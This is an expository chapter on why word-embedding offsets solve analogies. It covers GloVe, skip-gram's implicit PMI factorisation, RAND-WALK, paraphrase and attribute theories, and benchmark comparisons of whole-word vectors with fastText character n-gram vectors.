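The offsets of pairs like *walk : walked* are clearly more parallel than those of shuffled pairs. Skip-gram and GloVe aren't trained on analogies; they learn only from which words occur near which others, so the cause must be in those co-occurrence counts. Most theories start from the same regularity in ratios of co-occurrence probabilities, but they disagree about why text has it and how it survives compression into a few hundred numbers per word.

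### Ratios of probabilities

Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe around an example with *ice* and *steam*. From six billion words of text they estimated the probability that a word found near *ice*, or near *steam*, is *solid*, *gas*, *water* or *fashion*:

| Nearby word | Near *ice* | Near *steam* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
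| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

*Water* is by far the most likely neighbour of both words, so its probability doesn't help to tell them apart. The ratio of a neighbour's probabilities for the two words does help, because it is far from 1 only when the neighbour goes with one word and not the other.

Suppose each word i has a vector wᵢ, and a second vector cᵢ for when it is the neighbour of another word. The offset between *ice* and *steam* would store the ratios if, for every neighbour j,

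(w_ice − w_steam) · cⱼ = log [ P(j | ice) / P(j | steam) ]

This holds if wᵢ · cⱼ = log P(j | i), which is log Xᵢⱼ − log Xᵢ, where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times j occurs near i and Xᵢ is the total for i. GloVe replaces log Xᵢ with a learned number bᵢ, adds another learned number b′ⱼ for the neighbour, and minimises

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The weight f, described in the previous section, gives rare pairs less influence. Pennington and colleagues also conjectured that "a is to a\* as b is to b\*" holds when the ratios P(j | a) / P(j | a\*) and P(j | b) / P(j | b\*) are about equal for every word j.

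### What skip-gram factorises

Skip-gram produces nearly the same result, although its design includes no such ratio. With negative sampling, it is trained to distinguish a word's real neighbours from k random words. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = wᵢ · cⱼ.

Real pairs turn up in proportion to p(i, j), and random ones in proportion to k · p(i) p(j). The best possible estimate is therefore p(i, j) / (p(i, j) + k · p(i) p(j)). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for x gives

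wᵢ · cⱼ = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] − log k = PMI(i, j) − log k

Levy and Goldberg proved in another 2014 paper that skip-gram implicitly factorises a shifted PMI matrix. It never builds the matrix, but multiplying its two sets of vectors together gives the PMI values minus a constant (1.61 when training uses five random words per observed word pair). The result assumes that the vectors are long enough to fit every entry.

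An invented table of counts shows how this produces equal offsets. Each word has 100 neighbours in total, and the PMI is in brackets:

| | he | she | crown | walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 40 (0.76) | 10 (−0.63) | 2 (−2.56) | 48 (0.27) |
| woman | 10 (−0.63) | 40 (0.76) | 2 (−2.56) | 48 (0.27) |
| king | 20 (0.06) | 5 (−1.32) | 50 (0.65) | 25 (−0.38) |
| queen | 5 (−1.32) | 20 (0.06) | 50 (0.65) | 25 (−0.38) |
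| **PMI, woman − man** | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| **PMI, queen − king** | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

For example, *man* and *he* make up 40 of the 400 pairs, or 0.1. Chance would give (100/400) × (75/400) = 0.047, so their PMI, the logarithm of the ratio, is 0.76. *King* has very different neighbours from *man*, but replacing *man* with *woman* or *king* with *queen* divides the count for *he* by four and multiplies the count for *she* by four, so the PMI differences are the same.

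If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly, the two offsets have the same dot product with every context vector, because log k cancels. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the offsets must be identical. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, proves for skip-gram that, under exact factorisation, the ratios match for every word if and only if the offsets are equal.

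Real vectors don't reproduce the PMI table exactly, so a theory of their offsets also has to cover vectors that only approximate it. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compressed the table for 10,000 words into 200 numbers per word with the smallest possible squared error. These vectors solved 8.4% of the Google questions, compared with 68.0% for word2vec vectors of the same size trained on the same text. Pairs that almost never occur together have very negative PMI values, and the compression uses most of its capacity to fit them.

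### A random walk through topics

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, approach the problem by modelling how text is generated. In their model, a discourse vector represents what the text is currently about and drifts slowly through the same space as the word vectors. At each step, the probability of a word is proportional to e raised to the dot product of its vector and the discourse vector. Because the discourse vector moves slowly, neighbouring words tend to share a topic.

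The main assumption is that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions. From this, the authors derive approximate formulas for the probability of one word and of two adjacent words, where d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant:

log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting the first formula, applied to each word, from the second gives PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's result, this one applies to vectors with few dimensions. It in fact requires them, because vectors can spread evenly only if there are many more words than dimensions.

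Arora and colleagues point out that the error in the PMI approximation appears to be larger than the difference between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question, so the arithmetic ought to fail. Earlier explanations had ignored this problem. Arora and colleagues argue that the arithmetic works because an offset has only a few hundred numbers to fit the ratios for tens of thousands of words, which averages out much of the error.

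The theory's weak point is its assumption that word vectors are spread evenly. Arora and colleagues found that their own vectors roughly satisfied it, but *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* cites 2017 experiments by Mimno and Thompson in which skip-gram vectors didn't. The theory also explains how noise averages out when the ratios match, but not why they match for some relations and not others, so it gives no reason to expect plurals to do better than synonyms.

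### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, drop the assumptions about how the vectors are arranged and begin with meaning. In their terms, *king* paraphrases the set {*man*, *royal*} if the words found near *king* have the same distribution as the words found when *man* and *royal* occur together. An analogy corresponds to two sets that paraphrase each other, here {*woman*, *king*} and {*man*, *queen*}. They then prove that, for every context word j,

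PMI(queen, j) = PMI(king, j) − PMI(man, j) + PMI(woman, j) + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error is log [ p(j | man, queen) / p(j | woman, king) ], which is zero if {man, queen} and {woman, king} are perfect paraphrases. The dependence error measures how much the words within each set depend on each other. Analogies should therefore work for relations where both errors are small.

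The proof is about PMI values and applies to word vectors only under further assumptions. Compressing the PMI table must roughly preserve sums, and every small set of words must have a nonzero probability of occurring together.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested whether the paraphrases exist. They trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia with a window of five words. Only 16% of the word sets needed for the BATS questions occurred together in a window, yet the vectors scored about as well on BATS as expected.

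For the sets that did occur, they ranked the correct paraphrase against all 100 million pairs made from the 10,000 most frequent words. If small paraphrase errors explained the correct answers, the right pair should be near the top. Its average rank was above 700,000 in every BATS relation they could test, and in the millions for most. Counts of three words together are unreliable in such a small corpus, and a rank of three million is still closer than 97% of the alternatives, so the link isn't pure chance. But the match is far too loose to single out *queen*.

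Allen and Hospedales had anticipated the problem of missing counts and assumed a corpus and window large enough to make every probability non-zero. Allen's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), reprints the 2019 paper with that assumption. The assumption addresses the complaint that most of the errors are undefined, but not the poor ranks of the rest.

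Another, simpler objection is that the equation balances whatever the probability that *man* and *queen* occur together near j. That probability appears in both the paraphrase error and the dependence error, with opposite signs, so it cancels out of the total. Skip-gram learns only from pairs of words, and pairs are enough to produce the regularity in the table above.

### The distance between the words of a pair

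*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* gives another condition, which depends on how often the two words of a pair occur together. It defines the co-occurrence shifted PMI as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

The csPMI of two words x and y equals log p(x | y) + log p(y | x), and is high when each word makes the other likely. Under the paper's assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as their csPMI increases. So if all pairs in a relation have the same csPMI, their offsets have the same length.

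Equal lengths alone don't make a parallelogram, so the theorem has two more conditions. csPMI(a, b) must equal csPMI(a\*, b\*), which makes the other two sides equal in length, and all four word vectors must lie in one plane. Allen and Hospedales had criticised an earlier version for relying on side lengths. The revised conditions still aren't quite sufficient, because four points in a plane can also form a crossed figure whose opposite sides are equal but not parallel. The two slanted sides and two diagonals of a symmetrical trapezium form such a figure.

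The other assumptions are strong too. The vectors must reproduce the PMI table exactly, context vectors must be scaled copies of word vectors, and every word must be equally likely to occur near another copy of itself.

Still, the condition implies that relations whose csPMI varies less from pair to pair should score higher. Across the 14 Google categories, the correlation between this variance and accuracy was −0.70. Common capitals had the lowest variance (0.35) and 95.4% accuracy, while currencies had the highest variance (4.01) and 9.2% accuracy. But city-in-state had 74.4% accuracy despite one of the higher variances (2.98), and adjective-to-adverb had only 50.0% accuracy despite a lower variance (1.99).

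For individual word pairs, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI was about 0.50, so the straight line only roughly describes real vectors. The paper also predicts that words with several meanings will cause failures. For example, "open is to closed as high is to low" makes sense to a reader, but all four words have other uses that affect their counts.

### Deleting the pairs from the text

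If the distance between *king* and *queen* depends on how often they occur together, deleting every sentence that contains both should ruin the analogy. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, using 300-dimensional CBOW vectors and a web corpus of three billion words. For each relation, they deleted every sentence containing both words of any of its pairs and trained new vectors on the rest. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, such as *king* and *woman*.

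| Relation | Full text | Pairs deleted | Any two words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man–woman | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| Nationality adjective | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Common capital cities | 61.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| All capital cities | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| City in state | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Currency | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| **Average, these six** | **51.9%** | **43.7%** | **41.2%** |
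| **Average, 20 BATS relations** | **18.3%** | **16.2%** | **13.3%** |

Most of the accuracy remained. The average loss on the Google relations was about a fifth even under the harsher rule, though the full list of capitals lost more than a third. Part of the loss came from having fewer examples of each word. For names and occupations in BATS, the harsher rule removed a million sentences and cut accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0%, but replacing them with sentences that contained just one of the words brought accuracy back to 34.9%. The experiment covered relations based on meaning and nationality adjectives, but not inflections like plurals and verb tenses.

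These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the csPMI condition causes similar offsets. After the deletion, the csPMI of each pair is minus infinity, so the exact theory would place the words infinitely far apart. But real vectors fit all the entries of the table together rather than reproducing each one, and *king* and *queen* still share thousands of other neighbours.

### Words as lists of attributes

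Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* why the ratios match and why the pattern survives both compression and deletion. They assume that each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. This puts words at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, an arrangement Rumelhart and Abrahamson mentioned in 1973. In the simplest version, every combination of attributes is a word.

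Each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. If two words have the same value for an attribute, their chance of occurring together is multiplied by 1 + s, and if they differ, by 1 − s, where s, between 0 and 1, measures the attribute's strength. The ratio M(i, j) = p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)), whose logarithm is PMI, is the product of these factors over all attributes. *King* and *queen* differ only in gender, as do *man* and *woman*, so the factors for every other attribute cancel, and M(king, j) / M(queen, j) equals M(man, j) / M(woman, j) for every context word j.

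If royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender 0.4, M is 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 for *king* with itself, 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 for *king* and *queen*, 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 for *king* and *man*, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for *king* and *woman*.

To turn this table into short vectors, one takes its top eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern with one number per word that the table only stretches when multiplied by it, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues reproduce the table best. Here are all four, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that the columns are the word vectors:

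| Pattern | Eigenvalue | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Royalty | 2.40 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Gender | 1.60 | −0.63 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| Royalty × gender | 0.96 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.49 |

With two numbers per word, *king* and *queen* have the same vector, so the analogy can't be solved. A third number adds gender, which makes king − man + woman exactly equal to *queen*. This is why accuracy grows with dimension. Each attribute has its own pattern, and a relation becomes solvable once the vectors have enough dimensions to include the pattern for its attribute. Stronger attributes have larger eigenvalues, so they are included at lower dimensions.

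The analogy fails on the fourth number, which is 0.49 for *queen*, but the arithmetic gives −0.49 − 0.49 − 0.49 = −1.47, because this pattern encodes a combination of attributes instead of a single one. When there are many attributes of very different strengths, a combination of strong attributes can come before a weak single attribute. For example, two attributes of strength 0.8 and 0.7 have a product of 0.56, so their combination comes before a single attribute of strength 0.3. Accuracy on M can therefore fall as the vectors gain dimensions.

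Taking the logarithm removes the problem because it turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. The table of log M values then has at most d + 1 patterns with non-zero eigenvalues, which together contain only the attributes and a constant. In the example, the eigenvalue of "royalty × gender" becomes exactly zero. Once the embedding includes all the attributes, adding dimensions doesn't change its accuracy. In simulations with eight attributes, log M reached 100% accuracy from eight dimensions onwards, whatever the strengths. On Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, log M was also more accurate than M, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions.

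The same reasoning explains why analogies still work despite noise and missing words. The eigenvalues of the attribute patterns grow in proportion to the number of words, 2^d, while the effect of random errors in the table grows only with the square root of that number. With 12 attributes, these factors are 4,096 and 64. Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the words in a 12-attribute vocabulary, which removes more than 97% of the table, and added noise. The analogies still worked well.

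They explain Chiang and colleagues' result in this way too, but in their own test they set the log M entries for the pairs of a relation to zero instead of deleting sentences. This makes *king* and *queen* occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. In the model, it changes one entry in each row of 2^d entries, too little to disturb the top patterns. On Wikipedia, it lowered accuracy only slightly. Chiang and colleagues may have seen larger losses because deleting whole sentences also removes the other information those sentences contain about *king* and *queen*.

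The model predicts that analogies will work for relations that change one attribute, provided that the attribute affects the surrounding words in the same way whatever the word's other attributes are. Verb forms fit this condition well, since *will* comes before both *walk* and *sing*. Synonyms don't, because no single attribute separates both *sofa* from *couch* and *car* from *automobile*. Capitals are harder for the model to explain. If *France* and *Paris* differed in a single attribute, true pairs would have far more parallel offsets than shuffled ones, yet the PCS of encyclopedic relations is barely above chance.

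Even for inflection, the average cosine between real offsets is about 0.30, while the noiseless model predicts 1. Korchinski and colleagues note that their model leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form a hierarchy.

### Learning one pattern at a time

Korchinski and colleagues start from a finished table of counts, whereas word2vec learns by adjusting its vectors step by step. Karkada and colleagues analyse that process. They replace the word2vec training objective with a simpler approximation near its starting point, where all the vectors are close to zero, and choose weights for the word pairs that make it exactly solvable. Training then amounts to fitting the dot products of the word vectors to this table:

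M\*(i, j) = (p(i, j) − p(i) p(j)) / (½ (p(i, j) + p(i) p(j)))

M\* is close to PMI when two words occur together about as often as chance predicts. At twice the chance rate, M\* is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. But for words that never occur together, M\* is −2, while PMI is minus infinity. This difference has a large effect on analogy accuracy. In the 200-dimensional test where compressed PMI scored 8.4%, compressed M\* scored 66.3%, close to word2vec's 68.0%. Setting negative PMI values to zero gave 50.6%.

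The solution also shows that when training starts from very small random vectors, the model learns the eigenvectors of M\* one at a time, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. An eigenvector with half the eigenvalue takes roughly twice as long to learn. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions. On Wikipedia, the first three eigenvectors corresponded to biography, government and geography.

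An offset such as *went* − *going* is spread over a handful of the top patterns, several of which relate to history or change over time. Karkada and colleagues treat the offsets of one relation as a shared direction plus random noise and measure the signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio rises as training adds informative patterns, then falls as later patterns add mostly noise. Relations whose ratio peaks higher tend to have higher accuracy.

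However, accuracy doesn't always fall with the ratio. Longer vectors also put words further apart, so *Tokyo* can remain the nearest word to Japan + Paris − France even as the arithmetic becomes less exact. Accuracy can therefore stay level while the offsets become less parallel. The analysis assumes that each word uses the same vector as a word and as a context, and the experiments don't include GloVe.

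*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends this approach from yes-or-no attributes to hidden variables that change continuously, and shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's embedding can recover the variable even when the counts are noisy. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) tracks how parallel the offsets for two concepts become during the training of networks with several layers, without assuming that the data is text.

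*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses hierarchies, which Korchinski and colleagues left open. It finds that words close together in WordNet's tree of broader and narrower terms occur together more often than chance, on average, and that this excess falls quickly to zero as the distance grows. Its theory derives the arrangement of the word vectors from that average and ignores how much individual pairs depart from it, but an analogy question such as "dog is to mammal as ..." depends on individual pairs.

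## Whole-word vectors and character n-gram vectors compared

CBOW, skip-gram and GloVe treat every word as an indivisible unit. They don't use the fact that *walk* and *walking* share four letters, so any similarity between the two vectors has to come from the words around them. fastText, a later method from Facebook's AI lab, extends skip-gram to use the letters inside each word. It scores much higher on questions about word form and about the same, or slightly lower, on questions about meaning. The gain on word form could come from more consistent offsets, or only from words with similar spelling having similar vectors.

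### Whole-word vectors by type of question

Mikolov and colleagues at Google compared CBOW and skip-gram on the same 320 million words, and later on larger texts. The last three rows of this table come from the original GloVe experiments, which ran all three methods on one text of six billion words:

| Text and vector length | Method | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 million words, 640 numbers | CBOW | 24% | 64% |
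| | Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |
| 783 million words, 300 numbers | CBOW | 15.5% | 53.1% |
| | Skip-gram | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| 6 billion words, 1,000 numbers | CBOW | 57.3% | 68.9% |
| | Skip-gram | 66.1% | 65.1% |
| 6 billion words, 300 numbers | CBOW | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| | Skip-gram | 73.0% | 66.0% |
| | GloVe | 77.4% | 67.0% |

Skip-gram's lead over CBOW on semantic questions shrinks from 31 points to 9 over the table, so the first two rows alone don't establish that skip-gram is better for meaning and CBOW for grammar. In the first comparison, the two methods had the same text and vector length, but CBOW looked at four words on either side, while skip-gram looked up to ten words away. The GloVe experiments gave both methods a window of ten.

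CBOW averages the vectors of all the neighbours in a window and predicts the middle word from the average, while skip-gram makes a separate prediction for each neighbour. A rare name is only one of eight words in a CBOW average, which may be why CBOW needs more text to learn the capitals and currencies in the semantic questions.

On the six billion words, the three methods are within 1.4 points of each other on syntactic questions but almost 14 points apart on semantic ones. The choice of text also matters more for semantic questions. GloVe's syntactic accuracy rose steadily with the amount of text, from 61.5% on 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia to 69.3% on 42 billion words from the web, but its semantic accuracy fell from 80.8% on Wikipedia to 77.4% when newswire was added. GloVe's developers point out that Wikipedia has thorough articles on most of the cities and countries in the test.

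The GloVe vectors from 2024 show a weaker version of the same pattern. Carlson and colleagues trained one set on 11.9 billion words of Wikipedia and news and another on 220 billion words of mostly web pages and Reddit posts. The vectors trained on the larger text scored 3 points higher on the MSR set, which tests only word forms, and 1 point lower on the Google set, which has many questions about capital cities.

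### The context window

Linzen trained three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed only in window size. With two words on either side, 3CosAdd solved 70% of the questions that go from a verb's base form to its third person (*decrease : decreases*), compared with 44% with ten words on either side. The wider window did better on questions about American cities and their states, solving 68% compared with 42% for the narrow one.

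This fits Levy and Goldberg's suggestion that a few common words, such as *will*, provide most of the evidence about a verb's form. These words usually stand right beside the verb. In a ten-word window, they appear near both forms of the verb and no longer distinguish them. Chicago and Illinois are related by topic, and the words that indicate the topic can be anywhere in the sentence. Word order also matters for grammar, since windows containing only the words to the left also raised syntactic accuracy in the GloVe experiments.

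Overall accuracy doesn't show how much the vector offset contributes. Linzen's three sets of vectors, with windows of two, five and ten words, scored 53%, 60% and 58%. The Only-b rule, which ignores the example pair, scored about 11%, 24% and 25% on the same sets. The offset therefore added about 42 points for the two-word window, which had the lowest accuracy, and about 33 for the ten-word window. Choosing vectors by accuracy would favor the five-word window, although the two-word window is the better choice for consistent offsets.

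"Narrow for grammar, wide for meaning" is only a tendency, though. Gladkova and colleagues varied the window from two to eight words for count vectors compressed to 1,000 numbers, and nearly all of the 40 BATS relations did best with two to four words. These are some of their results:

| Relation | 2 words | 4 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *follow : follows* | 27% | 39% | 29% |
| *following : followed* | 23% | 34% | 35% |
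| *York : Yorkshire* | 11% | 18% | 17% |
| *Lincoln : American* | 19% | 3% | 4% |
| *sofa : couch* | 19% | 13% | 6% |

Synonyms and nationalities of famous people are semantic relations, yet they did best with the narrowest window. For synonyms, this may be because they can replace each other in a phrase and so have similar immediate neighbours, whereas a wide window also makes *sofa* similar to *lamp* and *carpet*.

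### How fastText builds a word from its letters

A whole-word method needs enough occurrences of each form to learn its vector. This is a handicap in languages with many forms. A French or Spanish verb often has more than forty, and Finnish nouns have fifteen cases, so many forms occur rarely or never in the training text. fastText, which Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, lets the forms of a word share what they learn. For the word *where* it works like this:

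1. Put a mark at the start and the end of the word, which gives `<where>`. The marks distinguish prefixes and suffixes from letters in the middle. The word *her* becomes `<her>`, which is different from the `her` inside *where*.
2. Cut out every run of three to six characters, or character n-gram. The runs of three, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also lists, are `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`. There are four runs of four (`<whe`, `wher`, `here`, `ere>`), three of five and two of six.
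3. Add the whole marked word as one more piece. *Where* now has 15 pieces.
4. Look up the vector of each piece and add them all up. The sum is the vector for *where*.

Training is the same as for skip-gram with negative sampling, except for the function that scores a word w against a context word c. Skip-gram uses the dot product of their two vectors, u_w · v_c. fastText replaces u_w with the sum over the set G_w of the word's pieces:

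s(w, c) = Σ_g∈G_w z_g · v_c

Here z_g is the vector of piece g. Each context word still has a single vector. Every time *walking* occurs in the text, training adjusts the vectors of all its pieces, including `<walk` and `ing>`, which also changes the vectors of *walk* and *jumping*. The whole-word piece lets a word's vector differ from the one its n-grams alone would give.

To limit memory, fastText hashes n-grams into two million slots, so unrelated n-grams sometimes share a vector. It processes about 105,000 words per second per thread, compared with 145,000 for skip-gram.

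For a word that never occurred in training, fastText combines the vectors of its n-grams. Bojanowski and colleagues examined which n-grams make such a word similar to a known one. *Microcircuit* matched *chip* through n-grams that roughly correspond to *micro* and *circuit*, and the *-ness* in *scarceness* matched the *-ity* in *rarity*. Those two suffixes have no letters in common, so their vectors must reflect something about usage.

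*Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) describes a later version that adds the word's own vector to the average of its n-gram vectors, instead of summing all the pieces. The whole-word vector of *where* is one of fifteen terms in the original sum, but in the later formula it is added to the average of the other fourteen. Two sets of vectors called "fastText" can therefore depend on spelling to different degrees.

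### Gains and losses in four languages

Bojanowski and colleagues trained skip-gram, CBOW and fastText on Wikipedia in each language, with 300 numbers per word and a window of up to five words:

| Language | Questions | Skip-gram | CBOW | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | Semantic | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.5% |
| | Syntactic | 52.8% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| German | Semantic | 66.5% | 66.8% | 62.3% |
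| | Syntactic | 44.5% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| English | Semantic | 78.5% | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| | Syntactic | 70.1% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Italian | Semantic | 52.3% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| | Syntactic | 51.5% | 51.8% | 62.7% |

On syntactic questions, fastText beats skip-gram by 25 points in Czech, 12 in German, 11 in Italian and 5 in English. On semantic questions, it is 4 points worse in German and within 2 points of skip-gram in the other three languages. The researchers left out questions containing words missing from the training text, so none of the gain comes from building vectors for unseen words.

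Skip-gram and CBOW differ by at most 2.4 points in this table. The large semantic gap of 2013 disappears when both methods use the same window and training shortcut, which suggests that the settings caused it, not a lasting difference between the methods.

Results for Tatar, another language with many word forms, divide the same way. In *SART* (2019), a set of Tatar test questions, skip-gram scored higher than fastText on semantic questions and lower on syntactic ones.

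The length of the n-grams affects both types of question. Here the first row repeats the skip-gram scores, and the others use only n-grams of the lengths shown:

| Lengths used | German semantic | German syntactic | English semantic | English syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (skip-gram) | 66.5% | 44.5% | 78.5% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 59% | 45% | 78% | 70% |
| 3 to 6 (default) | 62% | 56% | 77% | 74% |
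| 5 to 6 | 64% | 56% | 79% | 74% |
| 6 | 65% | 54% | 80% | 72% |

Longer n-grams recover most of the loss in semantic accuracy in German and all of it in English. Short n-grams occur in many unrelated words, which probably pulls those words' vectors together. Bojanowski and colleagues admit that they chose the default range of lengths arbitrarily, and *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2021) notes that they didn't look for the best lengths in Czech or Italian. The scores for those two languages might be higher with other lengths.

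Another option is to split each word into the fewest parts that also occur in other words, so *spatiotemporal* becomes *spati*, *o* and *temporal*. El-Kishky, Xu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Parsimonious Morpheme Segmentation with an Application to Enriching Word Embeddings*, and vectors that included these parts did consistently better in their evaluations.

Most German inflections are short, such as *-en* or *-te*, so a six-character n-gram nearly always includes part of the stem. N-grams of that length can bring the forms of one verb closer together, but they can hardly represent an ending shared by many verbs. In the last row of the table, they still keep about 9 of the 11 or 12 points that fastText gains on German syntax, so most of that gain seems to come from shared stems. In English they keep only about half of the gain, so shorter n-grams, and therefore endings, seem to matter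 more there.

### What spelling can do without any text

Suppose that fastText had never read anything and each piece had a random vector of length 1. With hundreds of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between two words depends only on the pieces they share:

cos(v, w) ≈ shared pieces / √(pieces in v × pieces in w)

*Jump* has 10 pieces and *jumping* has 23, and 6 are in both, which gives a cosine of 6 / √230, or 0.40. These are the scores for "walk is to walking as jump is to ...":

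| Candidate | cos with *jump* (b) | cos with *walk* (a) | cos with *walking* (a\*) | 3CosAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jumping | 0.40 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| jumps | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| jumped | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| talking | 0 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

*Jumping* scores highest among the forms of *jump*, even though the vectors contain no information about how people use these words. *Talking* scores slightly higher than *jumping* because it shares the ending *-alking* with *walking*, so a real model would need only a little information about usage to get the answer right.

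Most of the score for *jumping* comes from its closeness to *jump*, but the ending helps too. The offsets from *walk* to *walking* and from *jump* to *jumping* share the n-grams `ing`, `ng>` and `ing>`, and have a cosine of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for mismatched pairs such as *walk : reading* and *help : jumping*. So the pairing consistency score (PCS), which ignores closeness, would probably also be above chance for these random vectors. In fastText, spelling can make offsets consistent, just as it can make words close.

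Shared n-grams can also give words with different meanings similar vectors. *Austria* and *Australia* share 11 n-grams and have a cosine of 0.41, slightly higher than *jump* and *jumping*. Training on text then has to separate the two countries' vectors, which may be part of the reason fastText gains nothing on semantic questions.

The trained vectors still show the influence of spelling. Bojanowski and colleagues list the two nearest neighbours of *tiling* as *tile* and *flooring* for fastText, and *bookcases* and *built-ins* for skip-gram. For *micromanaging*, fastText gives *micromanage* and *micromanaged*, while skip-gram gives *defang* and *internalise*. These are rare words picked by hand, and fastText clearly has the better neighbours, but several of them are other forms of the query word. The researchers also removed one n-gram at a time to find the one that changed a word's vector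 most. For *kindness* it was `ness>`, and for *unlucky* it was `<un`, so some n-grams do act as prefixes and suffixes.

### What usage can do without any spelling

Whole-word vectors provide the opposite control, since every regularity in them comes from usage. Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017) remark in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality* that all morphology is "effectively suppletive" for such vectors. A suppletive form is unrelated in form to its base, like *went* and *go*, and a whole-word method treats *walked* and *walk* as equally unrelated.

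Finley and colleagues combined the Google, MSR, SemEval and BATS questions into 147 categories with 152,251 questions, and tested 200-dimensional CBOW vectors trained on Wikipedia. They scored each question by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the correct word in the program's ranked list. Their baseline used the correct word's position among the neighbours of a\* or of b, whichever was better. The gain over this baseline measures how much the vector arithmetic improves on similarity alone. The baseline is a stricter control than Only-b because it also covers cases like "banana is to yellow as sky is to blue", where the answer, "blue", is close to a\*, "yellow".

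| Type of relation | Categories | Average gain in reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities (*Athens : Greece*) | 10 | 0.420 |
| Inflection | 30 | 0.345 |
| Derivation | 12 | 0.106 |
| Other relations of meaning | 95 | 0.000 |

The arithmetic improves scores on inflection questions a lot, even though these vectors are learned without using spelling. Verbs and adjectives gain more than nouns. In the BATS questions, the arithmetic raised the score for changing a verb to its third-person form from 0.239 to 0.843. It raised the score for regular plurals only from 0.674 to 0.835, and for plurals with a spelling change, such as *wife : wives*, from 0.603 to 0.662. The baseline for nouns is already high, and Finley and colleagues suggest that English plurals also affect the rest of the sentence less, because only a subject has to agree with its verb.

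They explain the whole ranking by how many nearby words distinguish the two words in a pair. An offset is reliable if only a small set of words occurs near one and not the other. The contexts of *hot* and *hotter* differ mainly in a few grammatical words. Male–female pairs are the only group of ordinary nouns that does well, because *he*, *she* and similar words mark the difference. A name like *Amsterdam* refers to one thing, so its contexts are less varied than those of *dog*, which refers to many different animals.

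Derivation is in between because its effects are partly grammatical and partly a matter of meaning. Affixes that mainly change the part of speech (*-ly*, *-ness*, *-ment*, *-tion*) gained more than those that mainly change the meaning (*-less*, *-able*, *re-*, *over-*). The same affix can also come to mean different things in different words. *Recruitment* is the act of recruiting, but a *government* is usually the body that governs. This account does not follow the usual split between semantic and syntactic questions, but it fits the attribute model in the previous section, in which an offset works when one attribute affects the surrounding words in the same way for every pair.

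The type of relation explains only 39% of the variation in gain between questions, and the choice of words in the questions also matters a great deal. With the same vectors, the reciprocal rank for comparatives was 0.896 on the Google questions, 0.659 on MSR and 0.570 on BATS.

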